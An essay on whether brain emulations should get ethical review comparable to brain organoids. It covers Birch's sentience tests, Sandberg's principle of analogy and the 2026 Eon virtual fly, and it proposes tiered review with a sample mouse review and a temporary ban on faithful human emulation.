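Many existing rules for tissue, such as those on donor consent, have nothing to do with whether the tissue can feel. Some people also think human life has a dignity that limits how researchers may use it, whether or not it feels anything.

The 14-day limit on embryo research is another example. Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, treats human fetuses as sentience candidates only from the second trimester, about three months into pregnancy. If the limit existed only to prevent experiments on embryos that might feel, it could be much later. Birch accepts that the dispute over the limit mostly involves other values. The ISSCR's categories grew out of rules for embryos and embryonic stem cells, so they reflect those values too.

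Still, human origin does not explain why brain tissue gets special attention. A kidney organoid is just as human as a brain organoid, but the ISSCR's comment about consciousness and pain concerns only the brain. The law protects laboratory mice, which have no human cells, because they can suffer. Birch thinks similar rules would suit potentially sentient organoids better than treating them as mere tissue or as embryos.

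The first step is therefore not true of all the tissue rules, but the argument can use the weaker claim that a realistic chance of feeling is enough to justify review, even if there are other reasons for it. Those other reasons would strengthen the case for reviewing a human emulation. A person who agrees to a brain scan has more at stake than someone who donates skin cells, because a faithful emulation might contain the person's memories. This concern about donors would not apply to an emulated mouse.

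### Would an emulation be more like a brain?

An organoid has real neurons in an incomplete arrangement, while an emulation built from a connectome has simplified neurons in something close to the real arrangement. It is not obvious which is more like a working brain.

Research on the roundworm shows how much a wiring map leaves out. The OpenWorm project, which began in 2011, aims to reproduce all 302 of the worm's neurons in software. In 2014 its members connected an early version to a Lego robot. Sonar readings activated the artificial counterparts of the worm's touch neurons, and the artificial motor neurons controlled electric motors instead of muscles. Nobody had programmed specific behaviors into the robot, yet it stopped moving forward when something stimulated its "nose".

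Birch expected a full emulation to follow soon, but it did not. He attributes this partly to a lack of money and partly to the limits of the connectome, which does not show how strongly one neuron influences another, how experience changes that influence, or what happens inside each cell. For example, a worm steers toward a smell with the help of a single neuron. One part of the neuron's fibre tracks the position of the head as it sweeps from side to side, and another part tracks the strength of the smell. The neuron combines the two signals to adjust the worm's course. A model that treats each neuron as a simple switch leaves out this calculation.

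The missing chemistry matters even more for sentience. Birch's brainstem rule depends on whether tissue regulates arousal, which a real brainstem does largely by releasing slow chemical signals such as noradrenaline and serotonin. The 2024 fly model leaves out almost all such signals. A mouse emulation with the same omission might include every connection in the brainstem and still be unable to wake up or fall asleep.

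| Feature | Organoid in a dish | Emulation built from wiring alone | Faithful emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits | Partial and immature | Close to those of an adult brain | Close to those of an adult brain |
| Chemistry | Real | Mostly missing | Reproduced |
| Changing connections | Yes | Usually none | Reproduced |
| Body | Usually none | Sometimes virtual | Virtual |
| Exists today | Yes | Yes, for the fly | No |

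The second step is therefore true of a faithful mouse emulation, which would have a whole brain's circuits, working chemistry and a virtual body. No organoid comes close to that. The step is much less convincing for a model with only the wiring, because an organoid gets its chemistry from its cells, even if nobody understands it, while an emulation has only the chemistry that its modellers write into it.

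### Could software feel?

Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, quotes Anders Sandberg's list of the philosophical assumptions behind brain emulation, a field Sandberg, a philosopher, helped found. One is functionalism, the view that mental states depend on what a system's parts do, whatever they are made of. Another is that a mind does not have to be alive. Sandberg accepts that either assumption could be wrong and sees emulation partly as a way to test them.

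Tyler Bancroft, whom Chomanski also quotes, argued that people have to consider the possibility that a simulated brain is conscious. He reasoned that consciousness comes from the brain, which consists of cells that obey the laws of physics. Mathematics can describe those cells to any level of precision, and a computer can solve the equations.

The philosopher John Searle objected that simulating a brain need not produce consciousness, just as a simulated rainstorm does not make anyone wet. A functionalist can reply that a simulated calculator does give real answers. Bancroft's argument shows that a computer could reproduce a brain's activity, but not whether doing so would produce consciousness.

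Functionalists usually have more reason to worry about a faithful emulation than about an organoid. If consciousness depends on broadcasting information across the brain, as the global workspace theory implies, a complete mouse emulation would broadcast information as a mouse's brain does, while an organoid in a dish has little to broadcast. Birch and other researchers found no obvious technical barrier to building a simple global workspace in software. The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau accepts that his own theory of how a brain distinguishes perception from imagination and noise implies that very simple programs might be conscious.

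Critics can treat these results as evidence that the theories are too permissive, and Birch admits the results may be a sign of immature science. But this objection is weaker for emulations than for simple programs. A mouse emulation would copy the workspace along with the rest of the brain, so if the copy were detailed enough, it would probably include whatever the theories had left out.

Under the strong version of integrated information theory, by contrast, a living organoid would have some consciousness and an emulation almost none, however well it behaved. The theory concerns the physical causes and effects within a system, so the computer's hardware matters and the program does not. In an ordinary computer, a limited number of processors update the simulated neurons in turn, and the physical connections between those processors look nothing like a brain's. This is a principled reason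 to treat organoids and emulations differently, since a program is arguably only a description of what the hardware does.

The strong version is too speculative for Birch's range of reasonable positions, and it does not rule out conscious emulations altogether. The same mouse emulation might be conscious on a chip whose physical parts were connected like neurons, so a reviewer who accepted the theory would still have to ask what machine the emulation was running on.

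Other views connect consciousness to living matter. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum suggests that consciousness may depend on how neurons convert information between electrical and chemical forms, in which case the brain's own materials may be essential. Chomanski notes that organoids may escape this objection to conscious emulations because they are made of the right materials. Another version is that feelings evolved to help a living body keep itself alive, and a computer program does not have to keep anything alive.

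An organoid has living cells, but it has no body to regulate, and technicians feed it. If feeling requires only living neurons, the organoid is more likely to feel than the emulation. If feeling requires a body that must keep itself alive, neither the organoid nor the emulation can feel.

Birch also thinks the usual choice between "the material matters" and "the material doesn't matter" is too simple. A brain has functions at many scales, from connections between large regions to chemical reactions inside a cell. Changing the material usually changes the smallest of these functions. Someone who thinks those small functions matter could therefore doubt that a simple emulation feels anything, but accept that a more detailed one might.

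The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed an experiment to test whether the material matters. Surgeons would replace part of a person's brain, such as the visual cortex, with a chip designed to do the same job, then ask whether the person still had visual experiences. Birch doubts that this would settle the question. If the experiences disappeared, the chip might have failed to copy a small but important function. If the person reported no change, another part of the brain might have taken over, or the person might be wrong about their own experience.

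The table compares what these views imply for two imaginary cases: an organoid with a working brainstem kept in a dish, and a faithful mouse emulation with a virtual body.

| What consciousness requires | Organoid | Emulation on an ordinary computer |
|---|---|---|
| A global workspace, in any material | Unlikely | Likely |
| The right functions at every scale | Possible | Possible, if detailed enough |
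| Physical integration (strong integrated information theory) | Some consciousness | Almost none |
| Living neurons | Possible | No |
| A living body that must keep itself alive | No | No |

The third step survives, because it requires only that software might feel. In fact, even a sceptic may have reason to be cautious. Suppose a reviewer gives the organoid a 10 per cent chance of being sentient. Let *p* be the reviewer's chance that software can feel at all, and suppose that if it can, a faithful mouse emulation has an 80 per cent chance of being sentient. The emulation is at least as likely to be sentient as the organoid when:

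0.8 × *p* ≥ 0.10, so *p* ≥ 0.125

With these invented numbers, someone seven-eighths sure that software never feels would still have as much reason to worry about the mouse emulation as about the organoid. Someone certain that software could not feel would have no such reason, but present evidence does not justify that certainty.

### Sandberg's principle

In his 2014 paper, *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg proposes a principle of analogy for treating virtual animals before anyone settles these disputes. Under this principle, people should assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly.

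He told Live Science in *Uploading the Mind* that people will probably never agree on whether software can suffer and that there is no easy way to prove it. He therefore prefers to be "better safe than sorry". If pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, researchers should not pinch an emulated mouse's simulated tail either. They could give the emulation virtual painkillers or leave out the systems that produce pain.

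The principle is attractive because it does not depend on a theory of consciousness. A committee already knows roughly how to treat a mouse, so it has a starting point for an emulated one. But someone must still decide when a model is close enough to the original to count as an emulation. The 2024 fly model is so simplified that treating it exactly like a living fly seems excessive.

When an emulation copies only part of a brain, the principle should be applied to that part, so a model of a mouse's visual cortex should get the protection appropriate to an isolated piece of cortex, not to a whole mouse. A faulty emulation might also suffer in ways the original never did. Sandberg himself warns that early scans of human brains could produce brain-damaged emulations that people would have a duty to look after.

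### Birch's test

Birch uses behaviour to decide when an emulation deserves protection. He considers a complete, neuron-by-neuron emulation of an insect, fish or mouse, moving around a virtual world or controlling a robot, to be a sentience candidate if it shows the same pattern of behaviour that makes the living animal one. Sentience might depend on processes too small to affect behaviour, but he does not think people should rely on that possibility.

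For an insect, the relevant behaviour could include tending a wound, learning to avoid a place where it was injured, and weighing the risk of injury against a reward. Walking well would not be enough to make a virtual fly a sentience candidate, but doing all of these things would, even if it was no more intelligent than a real fly.

A perfect emulation of a roundworm would not qualify, because Birch does not consider the worm itself a sentience candidate. He calls it an investigation priority, meaning that further research could plausibly make it a candidate and that human activity affects it in ways that could then call for precautions. He gives spiders and insect larvae the same status. He is confident that adult vertebrates are candidates but wants more research on larvae. This matters for emulation because the zebrafish that researchers are mapping is a larva.

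Birch's test and Sandberg's principle lead to different conclusions about an emulation that is still being built. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company that builds a human emulation called Emma by combining brain scans from thousands of volunteers. At first her thinking is so disordered that she hardly has beliefs or desires. After the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, she reaches a state resembling a dream or psychosis. After roughly another million, she can think coherently.

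For most of that time, Emma would not behave like a healthy person, so the behavioural test would not yet make her a candidate. Birch says that passing the test is enough to make an emulation a candidate and does not say that every candidate must pass, but a committee that used the test alone could miss the period when things were most likely to go wrong. Sandberg's principle would apply earlier, although Emma has no single original to compare her with. A sensible compromise would be to start with Sandberg's assumption once a model includes the circuits and chemistry that plausibly matter for sentience, and to treat behaviour as further evidence.

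### What comparable review would mean

Even if every step of the argument is sound, "comparable review" requires little under the present rules. The ISSCR exempts organoids in a dish from specialised oversight, so treating emulations the same way would exempt them too. The argument supports oversight of emulations only if it compares them with tissue that has become complex enough to need review.

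Harris and colleagues would question whether anyone should plan for such cases yet. They classify the risks of combining organoids with AI as observed, plausible or possible, and put consciousness in the last group. They would rather spend limited resources on protecting animals that are clearly sentient. The same objection applies to emulations, since no faithful one exists. This is a good reason not to require full reviews for today's worm and fly models, but a weaker reason to avoid planning, because a team that sets out to emulate a mouse will know its aim years before it succeeds.

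For a similar reason, Birch thinks regulation should go further than current technology requires. He proposes licences for companies whose work carries even a small risk of creating an artificial sentience candidate. A company would have to justify its project to an independent panel and disclose the number and kind of candidates it was creating. If it saw behaviour that counts as a sign of sentience in animals, it would have to publish the observation immediately.

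The philosopher Thomas Metzinger prefers a moratorium. Birch thinks this is worth debating, and says one version would cover any neuron-by-neuron emulation of an animal that is a sentience candidate. Birch leans toward licensing because emulations could eventually replace some experiments on living animals. That benefit would be much smaller if the emulations turned out to feel pain and researchers had used them without limit.

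The rules for experiments on living mice fit an emulated mouse better than the rules for organoids do, because the mouse rules already assume a complete animal with recognisable behaviour. The organoid debate is more useful for deciding what to do before a system reaches that stage, when nobody can be sure whether there is anything to protect.

### How emulations differ from tissue in practice

An organoid matures over months or years, so any capacity to feel would probably develop along with it. An emulation of an adult mouse might have an adult's circuits and habits from its first run. The modellers would still have improved it gradually, but they could add a major feature, such as a working system for arousal, in a single update.

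An emulation is also far easier to copy than an organoid. A laboratory that wants another organoid has to grow it, and no two turn out exactly alike. Bradley and Saad point out that an emulation would need vastly more computing power to develop than to run, so its owner could profit by running many copies. If an experiment caused an emulated mouse an hour of pain, running it on a thousand copies would cause a thousand hours of pain.

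An emulation need not run at the speed of a living brain. The Fudan University model ran about 120 times slower than real time, but a small emulation on a fast computer might run much faster than the animal's brain. A limit in calendar days would then be a poor guide to how much the emulation had experienced. A Gizmodo article on Sandberg's ideas also raises the question of whether a human emulation would have a right to run in real time so it could take part in ordinary society.

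Researchers can pause an emulation and later continue from exactly the same state, whereas an organoid's cells keep living and changing even when researchers pause the experiment. Researchers can also restore an emulation from a backup, which makes death harder to define. Sandberg told Live Science that an emulation destroyed and then restored would lose only its memories since the last backup, a kind of partial death that seems less bad than the ordinary kind.

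In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson opposes the irreversible destruction of thoughts and perspectives, so he thinks deleting an emulated human brain would be as terrible as killing a person only if no other copy existed. This is a plausible account of what is lost when a mind disappears, but it does not excuse causing pain. Restoring an earlier backup removes the memory of a painful experience, but the experience still happened.

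Editing gives researchers still more control. Emma's company erases her memories, changes her values and returns her to her most productive states. The company finds that she does office work best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a pleasant holiday. An organoid also depends entirely on its laboratory, but nobody can edit its memories. Chomanski argues that the extreme vulnerability of emulations is mainly a problem for institutions to solve, because relying on the good character of whoever controlled the computer would be unsafe.

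The same control lets researchers save the state of every simulated neuron at every step, whereas an experimenter with an organoid can record only where there are electrodes. A complete record would make it easier to check whether a pain circuit had been active, though not whether the activity felt like anything. It could even make people too dismissive. Aaronson observes that a program may look crude and mechanical once someone can read and trace its code, however impressive its behaviour had seemed.

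An emulation with a virtual body can show behaviour, which an organoid in a dish mostly cannot. Researchers could offer an emulated mouse a painkiller and see whether it chose the drug. Sandberg thinks a human emulation would be the most informative case, because people could ask it whether it was conscious or in pain.

Behaviour can also mislead. Birch describes robotic patients at Imperial College London that make pained faces when trainee doctors press on them. These faces are not evidence of pain, because designers programmed them. An emulation's behaviour would be better evidence if it came from the copied brain and nobody had tried to produce it. For example, if a virtual fly fitted only to data on feeding began tending its wounds, that would be a reason for concern. It would be much weaker evidence if the modellers had adjusted the fly until it did so.

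## A graded review scheme for brain emulation milestones

Researchers can copy, speed up, pause and edit an emulation, but not an organoid. These differences make some organoid rules useless for software and others easier to apply. None of the main proposals for overseeing emulation sorts projects into review tiers, so the scheme below borrows what it can from the organoid rules and adds new parts where they fail.

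### Existing proposals

The most direct proposal is the *Ethics Framework* of the Carboncopies Foundation, which supports research on whole brain emulation. The framework has four themes: personal identity, moral status, fair access, and safety and oversight. It calls for safety review, transparency, accountability, and oversight that is in place before it is needed. The foundation's summary does not specify which projects need review or what would trigger it. The framework is still open to public comment.

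*Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) proposes legal and ethical standards for fidelity, meaning how closely an emulation matches the original brain. The standards would require developers to run a minimum set of tests on the firing of the model's neurons and on abilities such as memory, planning and language. No agreed set exists yet, and Linssen and Koene think that even a comprehensive one could not prove fidelity alone.

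The tests are mainly meant to protect emulated people from bad software, which might give them mental disorders unknown in nature. They could also help a review committee, since the more closely a model matches a mouse on them, the more reason there is to think it might feel what a mouse feels.

*The case for emulating insect brains* (2018) recommends using insect emulations to work out ethical guidelines before anyone emulates a human. That order makes sense, although one of the paper's reasons is weak. It cites integrated information theory as support for conscious emulations, but the strong version of that theory counts against consciousness in emulations run on ordinary computers. Birch's licences and Metzinger's moratorium would both have legal force, but neither includes detailed rules for a particular experiment.

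### Which organoid rules carry over

| Rule for tissue | Verdict for emulations | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Review tiers | Carries over unchanged | Sorting projects by risk does not depend on the material |
| Exemption until more complex | Carries over altered | Developers know which features they are adding |
| Neuron counts | Fails | A model can have billions of neurons and little realistic wiring |
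| Brainstem rule | Carries over altered | It has to refer to what circuits do |
| Justifying why a simpler model won't do | Carries over unchanged | Developers can usually switch parts off |
| Time limits | Carries over altered | Calendar time is a poor guide to simulated time |
| Pilot runs and checkpoints | Carries over unchanged | Software can stop exactly where reviewers choose |
| Project logs | Carries over altered | They have to keep track of copies and updates |
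| Existing committees | Fails | Their authority depends on human cells or live animals |

The organoid exemption is weak because nobody may notice when the tissue has become too complex to qualify. Such changes are easier to notice in emulations, because modellers have to write each feature into the program and so know when they add noradrenaline or let connections change with experience. An exemption for emulations can therefore end when modellers add a listed feature, before anyone runs the model. It should cover one version of the model at a time, since a single update might add several features.

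Neuron count is a poor basis for setting review levels. The Fudan University model would count as human-sized despite its crude wiring, while a faithful emulation of a larval zebrafish, with about 100,000 neurons, would fall below any limit designed for mammals. Modellers can also lower the count by merging similar neurons into one unit, without necessarily changing much of what the model does.

Birch wrote the brainstem rule for lab-grown tissue, which rarely contains a working brainstem, but a complete vertebrate emulation includes one by definition. If the rule covers any circuits that regulate the rest of the brain and switch it between sleep and waking, it covers such an emulation from its first run, so review has to happen before that run. A mouse model that reproduces only the wiring would probably not meet the rule. Insects have no brainstem, but flies sleep, so a faithful fly emulation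 could meet this functional version of the rule.

Requiring researchers to justify a complicated model works even better for software than for tissue, because a modeller can often run the same emulation with some circuits disabled, while a biologist may have no simpler organoid that answers the question. Sandberg suggests leaving out the pain pathways if a study has nothing to do with pain. The team would still have to check that removing them had not disturbed something else.

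Time limits need a different unit. A committee can estimate how much an emulation might experience with a simple formula:

simulated time = number of copies × hours of running × speed

A speed of 1 means the model runs as fast as a living brain. A single model running at the Fudan model's speed of 1/120 would simulate 12 minutes of brain time in a day. A hundred copies of a mouse emulation running at ten times normal speed would simulate 24,000 hours in a day, or 1,000 days of brain time, which is longer than most mice live. The committee should limit both the total brain time and the time for each copy, because a thousand hours of distress for one mouse is a different harm from one hour for each of a thousand mice. Restarting a copy from a backup should also count toward the limit.

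Checkpoints are more reliable for emulations than for lab-grown tissue because a paused emulation does not keep developing during review. The main danger is that the developer could run a second copy past the checkpoint. Logs therefore need to record every copy, who holds it and how long it has run. The software can record much of this automatically, which is less work for researchers than filling in forms.

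The biggest gap is in what existing committees cover. The ISSCR chapter on laboratory research covers human stem cells, embryos, eggs and sperm, and animals that receive human cells. A program built from a published map of a mouse brain fits none of these categories. An animal research committee might approve the recordings and the killing of the mouse, but its review would end before the emulation first ran. *The Mousing Problem* (2026), a preprint about digital suffering, argues that no legal or ethical framework covers people who create software that can suffer, which seems right, at least for the tissue rules.

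Reviewing emulations may not require a new committee. Existing committees can handle specialised review of stem cell work, and an animal research committee could similarly review emulations, provided it was given the authority and recruited members who could inspect the code.

### Four tiers and two triggers

| Tier | What it covers | What developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Models of single circuits or regions with no virtual body | Follow ordinary research rules |
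| Logged | Whole-brain models, and any brain model linked to a body, that meet neither trigger | Publish an entry describing what the model includes and leaves out |
| Full review | Any model that meets either trigger | Get approval before the first run and accept time limits and checkpoints |
| Not allowed for now | Faithful emulations of a whole human brain | Wait until the conditions for a first run have been met |

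The arousal trigger applies if some of a model's circuits regulate activity in the rest of the model and can switch it between lasting states such as sleep and waking. It also applies if software does this for a large brain model, but not if a timer turns a small circuit on and off.

The behaviour trigger applies if the emulation behaves in the ways that make the living animal a sentience candidate, such as tending a wound. Developers can check for the arousal trigger before a run, but they may discover such behaviour only afterwards. If a logged model unexpectedly behaves this way, the team should pause the model and report it.

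Most of the rules draw on earlier work. The tiers and the requirement to consider a simpler model follow the ISSCR's categories. The arousal trigger adapts Birch's brainstem rule, the behaviour trigger uses his test for emulated animals, and the log extends the Nuffield Council's recommendation for organoids. The rest is new, including the assignment of emulations to tiers, the limits in simulated time and all the numbers in the mouse example below. The organisations behind the tissue rules have not endorsed applying them to software.

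### The fly: Eon Systems' demonstration

In early March 2026, Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, posted a video of a virtual fly that walked toward slices of banana, stopped to clean dust off itself, and then ate. The chief executive's announcement, *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026), called the fly "a real uploaded animal". Two days later, the company published a technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026).

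The demonstration joined several models that other researchers had already published. It ran in a loop:

1. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activated the matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
2. The brain model ran for 15 milliseconds. This was the 2024 model by Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, and his colleagues.
3. Software read the activity of a few neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and turned it into instructions such as "walk forward" or "groom".
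4. Controllers trained to imitate real flies moved a virtual body with 87 joints. The movement changed what the fly sensed, and the loop began again.

Eon disclosed the limits of its simulation. The simulated fly had almost no capacity to learn, and no hunger or hormones to change how it responded. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain, but Eon used only a handful and set some of their effects on the body by hand. The video also showed activity in a separate model of the visual system, which had little influence on what the fly did.

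*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that Eon also left out the nerve cord. This omission is serious because about 15,000 neurons there turn commands into coordinated leg movements in a living fly. The Transmitter's *Local circuits loop within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* reports that a map published in June 2026 suggests many local circuits share control of a fly's behaviour.

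Andregg gave the virtual fly's "behavior accuracy" as 91 per cent. A reporter for The Verge who had studied animal behaviour could not tell what that meant. The number matches the share of the 2024 brain model's predictions that proved correct in real flies. If it comes from there, it does not measure how accurately the virtual fly behaved, because the 2024 model had no body.

### What critics said about "upload"

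The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that the body model already contained the routines for walking and grooming, and the brain model only switched them on. The foundation argues that even random signals could have produced something that looked like a fly. It wants developers to show that the model's neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, including when the fly is doing nothing in particular.

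The LessWrong essay similarly argues that a simple script (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) could have produced much the same video. It also argues that people use the word "upload" to mean that the original has been transferred, as with a photo. Andregg replied that uploading has different levels. On that view, the 2024 brain model was already a partial upload before Eon gave it a body, and the word would no longer distinguish an upload from an ordinary model.

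Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggested in The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* that researchers test, as a control, whether a randomly connected network produces the same behaviour. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus said Eon had not published enough detail to show whether its fly was more accurate than such a network. Shiu accepted that the fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and said he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

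Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Kenneth Hayworth of the Brain Preservation Foundation, an adviser to Eon, had cautioned the company against claiming an upload without very good evidence. The critics are right to object to the word "upload", but Eon had still done useful engineering, and its technical account was much more careful than its announcement.

### Which tier the fly belongs in

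Requiring full review for any project that meets at least two of the conditions for size, connection and function worked fairly well for organoids, but it works poorly for brain emulation. Eon's fly emulation has too few neurons to meet the size condition, but it would still need full review because it meets the other two.

The functional triggers put the same fly in the logged tier, because it has no working arousal system, and feeding and grooming are not enough to make it a sentience candidate. This is a better result than the combined trigger gives. Joining brain regions is an achievement in tissue, but a model built from a complete wiring map has the connections from the start. The combined trigger would therefore send almost every whole-brain model with a virtual body to full review, however crude it was.

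A log entry could use Schons's seven scales for grading the biological accuracy of brain models. Eon's fly would score near the top for the share of the brain it covers and for its wiring, in the middle for its neurons, and near the bottom for learning and chemical signals. The entry should give each score separately, because an average would hide the low scores, which matter most for the arousal trigger. It should also include the result of the random-network control.

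Clear entries would also help the public. One participant in a forum thread started by Braathen leaned toward thinking the virtual fly could feel pleasure and pain, then became much less confident after reading Eon's technical account.

If Eon added the chemistry of sleep and arousal to its emulated fly, the fly would move into the full review tier. But most countries let scientists experiment on living flies with little or no ethical review, and it would be odd to protect an emulated fly more strictly than a real one. Birch likewise calls for consistency between the rules for organoids and those for animal research. For emulated insects, a short review focused on pain and the number of copies would be more reasonable than the full procedure, at least until the rules for living insects change.

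### The mouse: a sample review

A committee can work out in advance what it would ask about emulating a mouse, though no one is close to doing so. Schons estimates that mapping a mouse brain costs more than $1,000 per neuron, so mapping all 70 million neurons would cost over $70 billion at present prices. If past trends continue, researchers may not be able to record a whole mouse brain until late this century.

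Suppose a team wants to test a drug for absence seizures on a faithful emulation of a mouse that has them. The emulation's complete brainstem meets the arousal trigger, so the team must apply to the committee before the first run.

| Issue | Decision |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the drug stop the seizures at a dose that leaves the mouse normally awake? |
| Simpler alternative | Use a model of only the thalamus and cortex to find doses that stop seizures. Use the whole emulation only to test those doses for drowsiness |
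| Parts left out | Pain pathways, if the emulation still sleeps and wakes normally without them |
| Pilot | One copy for 10 simulated minutes, without the drug |
| Main study | Up to ten copies for 48 simulated hours each, or 480 hours in total |
| Checkpoints | After the pilot, after 1, 12 and 24 simulated hours, and after any change to the model |
| Afterwards | No further runs or sharing of copies without new approval |

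The committee would approve only the pilot at first. Its members would then compare the emulation's activity with recordings from living mice and decide whether the main study should go ahead. The team would have to stop a copy if:

- activity in regions linked to fear or pain stayed above the range seen in undisturbed mice for more than one simulated minute
- the emulation repeatedly chose a simulated painkiller over water
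- neurons across the brain fired in unnatural synchrony between seizures
- the emulation behaved so differently from a living mouse that nobody could interpret its condition

Unnatural synchrony may be a software fault. A computer calculates a model's activity in small time steps, and Linssen and Koene warn that neurons can wrongly fire together if the steps are too long. In that case, the team could restart from the last checkpoint with shorter steps. The final condition adapts the proposal by Lavazza, Farahany and Seth for mice with human grafts, whose usual signs of distress may become unreliable.

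Seizures of this kind arise mainly in circuits that link the thalamus and cortex, so the team could use the simpler, partial model to rule out most doses before a possibly sentient emulation received any. The committee would allow the second stage because the partial model could not show whether the drug made a whole animal sleepy.

The comparison with living mice is the weakest part. Researchers cannot yet record enough of a mouse's neurons at once to know what is normal for the whole brain. A committee should not approve the main study until there are good recordings of at least the regions in the study's stopping rules.

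Sandberg (2015), in *How much should we care for virtual mice?*, suggests that an experiment too painful for a living animal may also be too painful for its emulation. The pain limit for living animals is a good upper limit for each copy, alongside the limit on total simulated time. Replacing living mice should count in an emulation's favour, provided the team actually uses fewer of them.

### The human: consent

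Neither a living mouse nor an emulated one can consent. Human emulation differs because the person to be emulated can agree or refuse, and the emulation might later want something other than what that person chose.

The ISSCR's rules on cell donation are a useful starting point. Most donors can give broad consent to a range of future research, but using their cells for reproduction requires specific consent. Brain donation could work the same way. Permission to preserve and map a brain should not include permission to run an emulation of it, because running it might create a new person.

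Even specific consent from the donor would not be enough. The donor would probably be dead by the time the emulation ran, since the most likely method involves slicing the brain. The emulation would have to live with the donor's decision, and nobody could ask it before creating it. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) asks what developers should do if an emulation no longer saw the value of their project and stopped working on it. It also recommends excluding candidates too close to the research, because they might feel obliged to take part.

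The emulation's consent would be valuable once it could communicate, but in its early stages the emulation might be too confused to understand what it was being asked, and later, whoever controlled the computer could edit it until it agreed. Consent should therefore count only if an independent body can confirm that nobody has altered the emulation's wishes.

The scheme would also have to give emulated people a way to escape suffering. Linssen and Koene imagine an emulated person who is suffering and asks the operator to end the simulation and destroy the backups. They compare this to euthanasia and expect operators to disagree about whether to allow it. An operator could also cause harm by accident, or fail to stop hackers from torturing the emulation for a ransom. Linssen and Koene suggest that the law might let emulated people own the hardware they run on, as other people own their bodies.

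### The human: a prohibition for now

These problems are a strong reason to put a faithful human emulation in the ISSCR's tier for work that is currently unsafe or ethically unresolved. A permanent ban would be harder to justify. Some people may want an emulation of themselves, and Andregg hopes that uploads will be free from illness and able to keep up with advanced AI. If a faithful emulation would continue someone's life, a ban could deprive that person of something very valuable.

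A legislature could reconsider the prohibition once:

- faithful emulations of other mammals had run for long periods without unexplained signs of distress
- researchers had a way to recognise distress in an emulation too confused to report it
- the law protected an emulation's interests and said who could stop it and when
- an independent body could verify its consent

Reconsidering the general rule should be separate from approving a project, as it is for the 14-day limit on human embryos. Otherwise, a committee might allow the first human emulation because one dying volunteer had a sympathetic case.

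The prohibition would cover running a faithful emulation of the whole brain. Scientists could still map human brains and model single circuits. They could also run a model like Fudan's after logging it, if it met neither trigger. Nearly complete models would be the hardest cases, since a developer might leave out a small region to avoid the ban. A model that could reason or talk about its own experiences because of circuits copied from a human brain should fall under the prohibition, even if parts of the brain were missing.

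### If the triggers track the wrong property

The arousal trigger relies on theories that connect sentience to the brainstem or to something that does a similar job. If those theories are wrong, committees may spend years reviewing software that feels nothing. If sentience requires living cells, none of the emulations sent for full review will be sentient.

Cases the trigger misses are more worrying. A developer might emulate the whole cortex and thalamus of a mouse and feed in a constant signal that keeps them in a waking pattern. The model might have a global workspace, but it would have no arousal circuits and perhaps no body to behave with. The trigger already covers software that does the brainstem's job, but people could dispute whether a constant signal qualifies. A committee should treat the signal as qualifying if the model includes most of the cortex.

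Developers could also try to avoid the behaviour trigger by training an emulation to hide signs of pain. Reviewers would therefore need access to the model's internal activity and a record of its training. Even then, they could not be certain they were looking for the right signs.

The ISSCR had to replace its main criterion for embryo models after new experiments made it outdated. An emulation committee should expect to correct its triggers too, and should review them every two or three years. It could use the log to find older models that a revised trigger might cover.

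### Delay to useful research

Emulations could help many people and animals. Schons thinks they might show researchers which neurons to target when treating mental illness. Emulated flies or mice might also replace some laboratory animals. If review delayed these benefits by years to protect software that feels nothing, it would do more harm than good.

At present the scheme would delay almost nothing. The worm, fly and zebrafish models of 2026 would either be exempt or need a log entry, which might take an afternoon to write. The first faithful mouse emulation would need full review, but a few weeks of committee work would cost very little compared with mapping the brain.

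Once a mouse emulation existed and hundreds of laboratories wanted to use it, reviewing every run separately would be wasteful. The committee could approve a standard set of low-risk experiments, each with a fixed limit on simulated time, and let laboratories run them after logging the details. Only experiments outside the set would need individual review.

### Developers outside the system

Eon did not need a university committee's permission for its demonstration, and many people who experiment with brain models do not work for an institution. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes the male fly map as the largest brain map to date. Four days after its release, software engineers were showing it playing *Doom* and *Super Mario 64*, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026) reports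 that a master's student used GPT-6 to get a fly brain running in *Minecraft* in two days. Within weeks, people had also put versions into trading bots and web browsers, according to *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* (Pinheiro, 2026).

No committee could review all of this, and many hobbyists would not bother with a log. That matters little while the models are as simple as these, but it would matter a great deal if someone published a faithful mouse emulation. Anyone with enough computing power could then run it without limits, and nobody could recall the copies.

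The most important checkpoint for a vertebrate emulation is therefore its release. A team could publish its brain map, which cannot run by itself, and share the working model only with users who accepted the time limits. Some scientists would object because open data has helped fly research advance quickly. Their objection is strong for maps and recordings, but much weaker for a working model that might be able to suffer.

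For the next decade or more, a mouse emulation will probably require a large, expensive project. The people who supply its money, brain data and powerful computers can insist on review. Their influence will shrink as costs fall, so governments would need something like Birch's licences before mouse emulation became cheap.

Public criticism can also have some effect, as Shiu's more modest description of the fly suggests. But critics could respond only because Eon had posted a video. They would have nothing to examine if a company ran a mouse emulation in private.
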